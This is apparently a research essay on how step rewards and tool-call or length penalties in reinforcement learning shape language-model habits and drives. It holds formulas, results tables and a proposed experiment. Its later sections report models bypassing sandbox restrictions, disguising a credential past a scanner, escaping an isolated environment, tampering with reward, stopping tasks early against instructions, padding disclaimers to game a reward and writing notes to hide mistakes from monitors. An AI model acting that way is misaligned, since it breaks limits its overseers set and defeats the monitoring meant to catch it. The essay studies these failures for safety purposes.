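The clearest experiment would train copies of the same starting model in several ways, with the same questions, tools and number of updates, and then give every copy the same tests. The training would subtract the group's average reward from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a small bonus would not dominate the updates on easy questions.

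| Version | Training | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 point for a correct answer | Habits and drives that arise without a step reward |
| Search bonus | The same, plus 0.05 per search for up to three searches | The version under test |
| Shuffled bonus | The same bonus amounts, given to rollouts at random | The effect of extra reward that does not depend on searching |
| Planted drive | Imitation of examples in which a model gives up points and works round obstacles to search | Whether the tests can detect a drive at all |

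The starting model would also take the tests, both with and without a description of the search-bonus training in its prompt. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* recommends testing a copy given such a description because a language model may act out a history it has only read about. If that copy behaved like the model trained with the search bonus, the tests could not distinguish the effects of the training from acting out a description.

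The version with the search bonus will probably search more often, which gives it more chances to break rules and lose points. Researchers should therefore compare it with the outcome-only version at stages of training where both search equally often on ordinary questions. They should also train each version several times, because results vary by chance between runs. When comparing one run of each version, they would need about 700 questions per version to have a roughly 80% chance of detecting a rise in needless searches from 10% to 15%.

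In the main test, models would first train on documents stating that graders give no reward for searches. They would then get unfamiliar tasks, such as checking a household budget in an email, along with a verified answer. They would lose one of the 10 available points for each search, and the search tool would not work until the model took two steps to repair it, which the task would not require.

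If only the search-bonus and planted-drive versions repair the tool and search despite the charge, the bonus has created a drive. If the outcome-only version does both just as often, the drive came from ordinary training. A version that stops searching as soon as it learns that searches earn nothing was exploiting the reward. If it keeps searching on prompts that resemble training, but doesn't repair the broken tool and stops searching when charged, it has a habit. If the experiment fails to detect even the planted drive, it has to be redesigned before a negative result can count as evidence against a drive.

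The models should also answer some questions that do require a search. A model that had stopped searching altogether would otherwise pass every test.

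## Do penalties on tool calls and length remove the habits?

The usual remedy for excess steps is to penalize them, and this often works. A penalty of 0.05 points per call eliminated most tool calls in Zeng and colleagues' mathematics models and barely changed their accuracy. But a model that makes fewer calls may have kept the habit and learned a second one that suppresses it. Badly designed penalties also teach models to skip steps they need.

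### Ways to charge for length

The simplest design charges every attempt for every token. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) gives the formula

reward = original reward − α × length ÷ maximum length

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Wrong answers pay too, so a model that expects to fail does best by failing quickly.

Many developers therefore penalize length only in correct answers. In a common version, described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), the reward is 1 − γ × length for a correct answer, where γ is a small number, and 0 for a wrong one. The model then gains nothing by giving up early, but each token reduces the reward by the same amount on a hard problem as on an easy one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) includes a variant that compares the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers to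 the same problem.

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compares each attempt with the shortest and longest attempts at the problem:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

Correct answers always receive this score, but wrong answers receive it only when it is negative. The developers multiply the score by a weight and add it to the main reward. The scale adjusts to each problem, but this also magnifies trivial differences in length. If the attempts range from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the longest still scores −0.5.

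Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and used

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target − length|

where correctness is 1 or 0. The table applies all four formulas to the same attempts, with α = 0.2, a maximum of 4,000 tokens, a matching γ, a weight of 0.2 for the Kimi score and a target of 2,000 tokens.

| Attempt | All attempts pay | Correct answers pay | Compared with other attempts | Target length |
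|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.03 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.15 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

When the reward penalizes distance from a target length, a correct answer that is shorter than the target loses as much as one that is too long by the same amount. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that recommends search queries, warns that a model can repeat itself to fill an exact length budget. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version of their model that treats the target as an upper limit.

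*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalizes length only near the limit. The penalty starts after 16,384 tokens and rises steadily to 1 point at 20,480 tokens. Its purpose is to avoid abruptly penalizing sound reasoning that reaches the limit, not to make answers brief. Adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 38 to 41.

A charge can also depend on how easy the problem is. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, present a method for tool calls named EAPO, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by

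d + (1 − d) × e^(−extra calls)

Here d is the share of attempts at the problem that failed, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. One extra call cuts the reward from 1 to 0.45 if 14 of 16 attempts succeed, but only to 0.92 if two succeed. Models trained with tools rarely try a problem without them, so EAPO forbids tools in at least two of the 16 attempts to find out whether the model needs them.

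### A tiny penalty on an easy problem

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one when every attempt is correct, as with a bonus. If four correct attempts make 0, 0, 1 and 3 calls, their advantages are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63, whether the penalty per call is 0.001 points or 0.1. If two attempts are wrong and the two correct ones make 0 and 3 calls, a penalty of 0.001 per call makes the correct attempts' advantages differ by only 0.006.

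In *Act Wisely*, a study from Alibaba, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) identify the problem with penalizing tool calls in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. A mild penalty has almost no effect beside the differences in accuracy, while a harsh one suppresses tool use on hard tasks. They conclude that a penalty inside a combined reward can't curb needless calls. This is too strong, since Zeng and colleagues' penalty did curb them. The conclusion is more plausible for training that leaves out easy problems, because a small penalty has most of its effect on those problems. DAPO leaves them out by discarding groups in which every answer is correct, and Yan and colleagues did so by keeping only problems that a model sometimes failed before training.

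Their own method, HDPO, calculates two advantages. One compares all the attempts on accuracy. The other compares only the correct attempts on tool use, where a correct answer after T calls scores 1 ÷ (T + 1). Training combines them with weights of 1 and 0.15. If the only two correct attempts make 0 and 3 calls, their tool-use advantages are 1 and −1, which the weight reduces to 0.15 and −0.15, whether or not the group also contains failed attempts. The penalty therefore can't vanish when some attempts fail or reach full strength when all of them succeed. Early in training, few groups contain two correct answers, so accuracy dominates until the model improves.

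*GDPO* (2026) also standardizes each reward separately. On Qian and colleagues' tool-calling task, its correctness reward rose faster than GRPO's and ended higher.

### What the penalties achieved

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, an early study of tool penalties, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of calls. Let m be the calls in this attempt and n the fewest calls that have produced a correct answer to the question. If n is at least 1, their formula simplifies to

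factor = sin(π × m ÷ (m + n))

If two tool calls are enough, a correct answer earns the full reward with two calls, 0.87 of it with four and 0.71 with six. A separate formula covers questions that need no tool. Wrong answers earn nothing, however few calls they use. When Wang and colleagues added the reward for making few calls to the reward for correctness, instead of multiplying the two, the model earned more by skipping tools without answering correctly.

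The table compares OTC with existing agents that lack the penalty, and EAPO with models trained with GRPO. For EAPO's factual questions, accuracy measures overlap with the reference answer.

| Method and model | Test | Calls: no penalty | Penalty | Accuracy: no penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC with PPO, 7B | HotpotQA | 3.7 | 1.5 | 38.0 | 38.3 |
| OTC with GRPO, 7B | HotpotQA | 3.7 | 1.0 | 38.0 | 36.6 |
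| OTC with PPO, 7B | Bamboogle | 3.6 | 1.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| OTC with GRPO, 7B | Bamboogle | 3.6 | 0.8 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| OTC with GRPO, 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| EAPO, 7B | Four sets of factual questions | 2.9 | 2.1 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| EAPO, 7B | Five sets of mathematics problems | 0.96 | 0.99 | 60.2 | 63.5 |

The rows for OTC with PPO are the fairest test of its penalty on searches, because the search agent without the penalty was also trained with PPO. Even in this comparison, Wang and colleagues changed the prompt to say that the model need only call tools when necessary, which may explain part of the drop in searches.

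Across nine tests, EAPO reduced tool calls by 18% in two Qwen models and 25% in a Llama model. Accuracy rose by 7% to 10% in relative terms, or four to five percentage points for the Qwen models. The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement, because EAPO also gives extra weight to tokens in correct answers that the model was unsure about. On one set of mathematics problems, removing this weighting hurt accuracy slightly more than removing the penalty.

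The savings came from searches. On mathematics, the seven-billion-parameter model made no fewer calls than before. Before EAPO training, it solved 90.2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K without tools. After training, it still averaged about one call per problem, even though the penalty was designed to discourage calls the model didn't need. One possible reason is that the tool-free attempts came from prompts that prohibited tools, so the model may have learned to work without them mainly when told to.

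Yan and colleagues report a much larger drop in tool use with HDPO, from 98% under ordinary GRPO to 2%, although they describe these figures in one place as all tool calls and in another as redundant ones. Accuracy improved on all five tests in their direct comparison, including from 88.7 to 91.1 on V\* and from 51.0 to 54.1 on questions about scientific charts. Most of these gains disappeared when the weight was 0.20 instead of 0.15, and the V\* score fell to 87.4, below that of ordinary GRPO.

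Control over length is also fairly precise. On math problems, L1's reasoning was on average within about 3% of the requested length, and the version with an upper limit matched the accuracy of the same model trained without length targets. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial use of the same two rewards.

Newer methods try to penalize only unnecessary reasoning. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) penalizes a correct answer only beyond the length of an efficient one in the same group, and only at tokens where the model was unsure what to write next. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) penalizes particular words that mark overthinking. This shortened a small Qwen model's responses by 9% and a heavily compressed version's by 23%, while average accuracy rose by about two points in both. Penalizing random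 words instead had little effect. A few words evidently start much of the excess reasoning, as Wu and colleagues suspected "wait" and "however" did.

Developers of commercial models publish little about their penalties. *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company overhauled how it trained the model to think. GPT-5.1 used about 50 tokens to answer a request for a simple command, compared with 250 for GPT-5. On a test of real software issues, it worked longer than GPT-5 and solved 76.3% instead of 72.8%. OpenAI doesn't say whether a length penalty produced these changes. GPT-5.1 also had the highest rate of calculator hacking, so thinking less on easy questions did not keep it from making needless tool calls.

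### When models skip steps they need

Bamboogle's questions require two separate facts, but the larger model trained with OTC and GRPO averaged fewer than one search per question, and its accuracy fell by a third. The PPO version halved its searches without losing accuracy. The GRPO version may have done worse because its penalty is based on the fewest calls that ever produced a right answer to each question. A single lucky guess without searching can therefore set the target for that question at zero.

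Models can also learn to avoid tools when calls carry no penalty. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing code. With an outcome reward alone, its tool calls fell to zero while its total reward kept rising. Writing and running code often fails, so answering directly was safer. When the researchers gave the same bonus to every correct answer that used a tool, the model made more useless calls, such as displaying the unchanged image again.

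Their solution was to measure the need for tools before reinforcement learning. The model tried each question 16 times without tools. If it got at most half of these right, it made eight more attempts with tools. Successful tool use earned a bonus of 0.5 on questions where tools clearly helped, 0.2 where the evidence was weaker, and nothing where the model was usually right without them. A small penalty applied only after the sixth call. This model scored 85.9 on V\*, compared with 77.0 when the bonus was the same for all questions, and it used the counting tool on every question in a counting test. A general penalty on calls can't teach a model as directly which questions need tools.

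Length penalties can cut useful reasoning in the same way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that accuracy can collapse abruptly as responses shrink, often early in training. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a length penalty produced a fast, accurate model when training started from a late version of a small model, but training failed when it started from an earlier version. The late version could already write correct solutions of medium length, so the penalty could favour those. Moonshot found that a length penalty could slow early training, so it turned the penalty on only afterwards. In the RecGPT model, continued pressure to shorten responses removed the reasoning before the model had learned to keep its recommendations relevant.

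*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models, reasoning length affected accuracy mainly on questions the model answered correctly between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Accuracy on these questions was highest near the average length of a correct response and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer. A length penalty should therefore shorten responses with little loss of accuracy on questions the model usually gets right, and do the most harm on those it gets right only some of the time. GRPO-λ, a method described in the survey, applies its length penalty only to the groups with the most correct answers.

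A model might also do less of whatever the penalty counts and more of what it doesn't. One Python call can contain ten calculations, and a penalty on private reasoning doesn't limit the visible answer. Reasoning and answers can grow separately. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew rapidly without a length penalty while the thinking hardly changed.

The tool studies found little sign of such a shift. EAPO used fewer tokens and fewer calls than GRPO, and Lan and colleagues' search agent used 21.2% fewer tokens while also making fewer searches. Neither comparison shows how much work each call contained.

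### A lost habit or an opposing one

Training a model against needless tool calls could weaken its habit of calling a tool on certain types of question. It could also leave that habit intact and add a tendency to avoid calls. Either way, the model would make fewer calls on easy questions. When a tool is necessary, a model that has only lost the habit should still call it, whereas a model that has learned to avoid calls would be less likely to.

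An opposing tendency could explain the accuracy lost on Bamboogle, but so could the model misjudging its own knowledge. It is unclear which of the two happened with the 0.5-point penalty that stopped irrelevant tags from triggering searches.

Length training made L1's output length controllable without removing long reasoning. The same model writes about 500 or 3,600 tokens depending on the number in the prompt. However, Aggarwal and Welleck trained it specifically for this flexibility, which a plain length penalty might not preserve.

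Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggests that length penalties may have given some models a drive to stop. Greenblatt often saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 end large tasks early, skip substantial parts and give unconvincing reasons, even when told to continue until a stated condition was met. Sometimes the model checked the condition, found it was not met and stopped anyway.

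If stopping counts as a step, this behaviour shows two signs of a step-level drive, because the model disobeys instructions and does worse at the task in order to stop. But Greenblatt thinks stopping early would probably have scored better in training on similar tasks, so the models may only be repeating what earned reward. They may also have learned to finish before running out of room for text. Unreliable judgement could contribute too, since a single mistaken decision to stop ends the task, and mistaken decisions to continue are easy to miss. These are informal observations of models Anthropic has since replaced. Some users noticed the opposite in Opus 4.6, which carried on with work they had not requested.

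A controlled test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, each with no length penalty, a weak one or a strong one. Each copy would then do long tasks with a generous output limit and a stopping condition that a program can check. Researchers would count how often each copy stops before the condition is met and how often it continues afterward. Poor judgement should produce both errors, but a bias toward stopping should produce mostly early stops. If early stops become more common as the penalty gets stronger, the penalty is the likely cause.

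To find out whether the bias is a drive, researchers could adapt the test for a drive to search. Once the copies had learned that length no longer affects the score, researchers would give them unfamiliar tasks where stopping early requires a written request and loses points.

How easily a penalty removes a habit is poor evidence of how strong the habit was. Even a tiny penalty can have full force under GRPO, so a habit that disappears under one was not necessarily weak. The tool call that EAPO's model kept making on grade-school problems does not necessarily reflect a strong habit either, since the training may have given the model too little practice at working without tools.

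Testing how easily the behaviour comes back would be more informative. Researchers could tell a penalized model that calls are no longer penalized, or briefly train it on a few examples of needless calls, and compare it with a similar model that never had the habit. If the penalized model reaches its old rate of needless calls much faster than the other model does, the penalty suppressed the habit without erasing it.

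## Could a drive toward useful steps do serious harm?

No public evidence shows that a commercial language model has a drive toward useful steps, so judging how much harm one could do depends partly on theory. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that, in a tiny world, an agent that values a useful step even slightly for its own sake can end up with the lowest possible score.

### A world with three states

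The agent moves between a start, a halfway state and a goal, and at each time step it chooses to move or stay. It can reach the goal only through the halfway state. Each attempt to leave the start succeeds with only a small probability ε. The agent earns nothing at the start, loses 1 point for each time step at the halfway state, and earns M points at the goal, where M is large. After reaching the goal, it goes back to the start.

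The agent's task is to earn as much as possible per time step over the long run. If M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the agent spends about 100 time steps at the start, one at the halfway state and one at the goal, so a round takes about 102 time steps and earns 999 points.

Now suppose the designer, knowing that the halfway state leads to the goal, mistakenly gives it 50 points instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per time step | Mistaken reward per time step |
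|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the goal and begin again | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Stay at the halfway state | −1 | 50 |

The best policy under the mistaken reward is to stay at the halfway state forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Even a small mistake can cause this, since any reward above 9.9 for the halfway state has the same effect, and 9.9 is less than 1% of the reward for the goal.

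The theorem covers cases where the designer confuses a state's reward with its value, which is the reward the agent can expect from that state onward, measured against the long-run average. In this example, the halfway state is nearly as valuable as the goal, at 979 points above the start compared with 990. A reward that is 98% true reward and 2% value is enough to keep the agent at the halfway state. The same thing happens with any share of value, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

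The result occurs only if the agent can't reach the goal often. If attempts to leave the start succeeded half the time, the reward for the halfway state would have to exceed 333 points before staying there earned the agent more points than moving on. The halfway state must also lead to something good, have little value in itself and let the agent stay. If the agent had to leave after one time step, the extra 50 points would do no harm.

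### From human choices to step rewards

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* is mainly about rewards that a system learns from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. A common training method shows people two short clips of behaviour and assumes they judge only what happens in each clip. If they also consider where each clip is heading, the method learns value instead of reward. With clips of a single move, the learned reward then differs from the value only by a constant.

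The paper cites an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in this way on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward function rewarded it for being there and finishing the level would have ended the game.

The researchers only briefly mention rewards that developers write by hand, but the same arithmetic applies. A bonus for every tool call has the dangerous structure, because a model can call a tool many times but deliver its answer only once. A potential-based reward avoids this because it would add the 50 points when the model reaches the halfway state, not while it stays there, and subtract them when it leaves.

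Other parts of the example apply less well to language models. The example runs forever, whereas a rollout has a limit on tokens or turns and earns the outcome reward only if the model answers. The theorem describes the best policy for a mistaken reward, not what a trained model comes to value, so an agent that stays at the halfway state may only be exploiting a step reward. The example applies to a step-level drive only if we take the mistaken reward to describe what the model itself pursues, in use as well as in training.

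Even then, "severe" in the paper means only that no policy could do worse. In the three-state world, this is a loss of 1 point per time step. How much harm a real drive could do depends on how harmful the step is when the model repeats it without limit.

### What each step uses up

Too much checking and overly long answers mostly waste computation. The user waits longer and pays more, but the output limit eventually stops the model, and developers can penalize length in training. These habits do more harm when they crowd out something important, as when a medical model buried the advice to call an ambulance.

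Needless questions use up people's attention. Someone who has answered twenty of them may stop reading and approve whatever comes next, including the one request they should have refused. Needless questions would then be a safety problem as well as a nuisance, although the studies of clarifying questions did not measure this effect.

An agent that gathers information, gains access and persists past obstacles can take other people's data, use their servers and bypass restrictions that protect them. These harms don't appear on the user's bill, and a token limit isn't designed to contain them. Rereading a file the user supplied is harmless, but the same disposition can lead an agent with web access into a system whose owner never agreed to let it in.

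An outcome reward can reinforce persistence even if developers don't reward it as a step. Suppose a task can't be completed as specified. In seven of eight rollouts, the model stops and reports the problem. In the other, it gets around a restriction and passes the final check. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven honest ones −0.38.

Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour when they allow cheating or can't be completed without it.

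### Two reports of persistence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its environment and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point. On another task, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, and openly described what it was doing.

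OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole task instead of single actions. It then restored limited access. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts, and that training them to remember made the long-running model better behaved. OpenAI does not name any reward as the cause of the failures.

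Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed a limit on one of their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

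According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence, and many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Some cases have more ordinary explanations. For example, one model was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

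Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to naming a cause in training, since it is fixing or removing environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. But it has not traced the actions to a reward for intermediate steps, and an environment can encourage workarounds even when it rewards only the outcome. The Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) says the company also cautions that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives.

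Most of these actions served the assigned task, so they are better evidence of a strong pursuit of outcomes than of a drive toward any step. A few are harder to explain that way. When a resource OpenAI's model had been using disappeared, the model began exploring other machines, and tried to reach some belonging to other employees, without a good reason.

*OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, describes a separate incident in which an agent already had the data it needed but uploaded the file to a public service without permission, to create a source that its browser could cite. A model rewarded for citations during training might do this, but so might one that took an instruction to cite sources too literally. The report doesn't identify a reward.

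### Catching small drives early

One view is that a patchwork of small drives is manageable. These drives, which Redwood Research would class as kludges, show up as repeated behaviour that developers can count. A drive toward checking also gives a model little reason to hide the checking or resist correction.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The model was also writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version that had not learned these behaviours and changed the training environments. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify a run.

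The known damage is also limited so far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic had already identified four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and the search found no others as severe. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others are reviewing a far larger number of problematic actions. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, and the count includes failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

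Even visible problems have often gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first scan, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and was not discovered until August. Human reviewers at the company had also dismissed some automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer.

A model can also make its own behaviour harder to see. In 2.15% of the working summaries that OpenAI monitored during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model wrote instructions for its later self to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. The share fell to 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, but these models were concealing failures that monitoring is supposed to catch.

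Developers also tend to correct these drives one at a time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment involves resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods, but a reward learned from therapists' transcripts might assign value to each short period of resistance. The system could then earn more reward by repeating one-minute exercises forever than by curing the patient, who would leave. A responsible company would notice and fix this, but might then find the system pursuing some other intermediate goal.

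### More time and more access

The opposing view is that drives toward generally useful steps become more dangerous as agents improve, even if the drives stay the same. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting round a restriction each time one blocks it. A short conversation may involve no restrictions, but a task lasting several days might involve 200, which gives about a 2% chance of at least one violation. Across 10,000 such tasks, about 200 would include a violation. A more capable agent would also succeed in more of its attempts.

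A model can also affect outsiders without being released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI models without their usual safeguards escaped an isolated environment during a security test. They then broke into a database containing the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An experiment at Anthropic gives the strongest evidence that training can produce such behaviour. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's released models misbehaved as much. Anthropic stresses that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

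This experiment supports only part of the argument. The model became strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to succeed at tasks, which is closer to a fitness-seeker's motive than to a drive to search or check for its own sake. If anything, the experiment suggests that the more urgent danger is a model that pursues success in general, using whatever steps are available.

A drive toward access would add a different danger, because an agent that valued access for its own sake would keep collecting it after the task no longer required it. An agent that breaks restrictions only to finish its work should stop once the work is done, or once it has learned that reporting failure scores just as well. Repairing impossible tasks would also be less effective against a drive toward access, since the agent could seek access even when nothing blocked its task. The published incidents mostly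 began with an obstacle to the assigned work. Apart from a few odd cases such as the needless upload, they show little sign of agents seeking access they had no use for.
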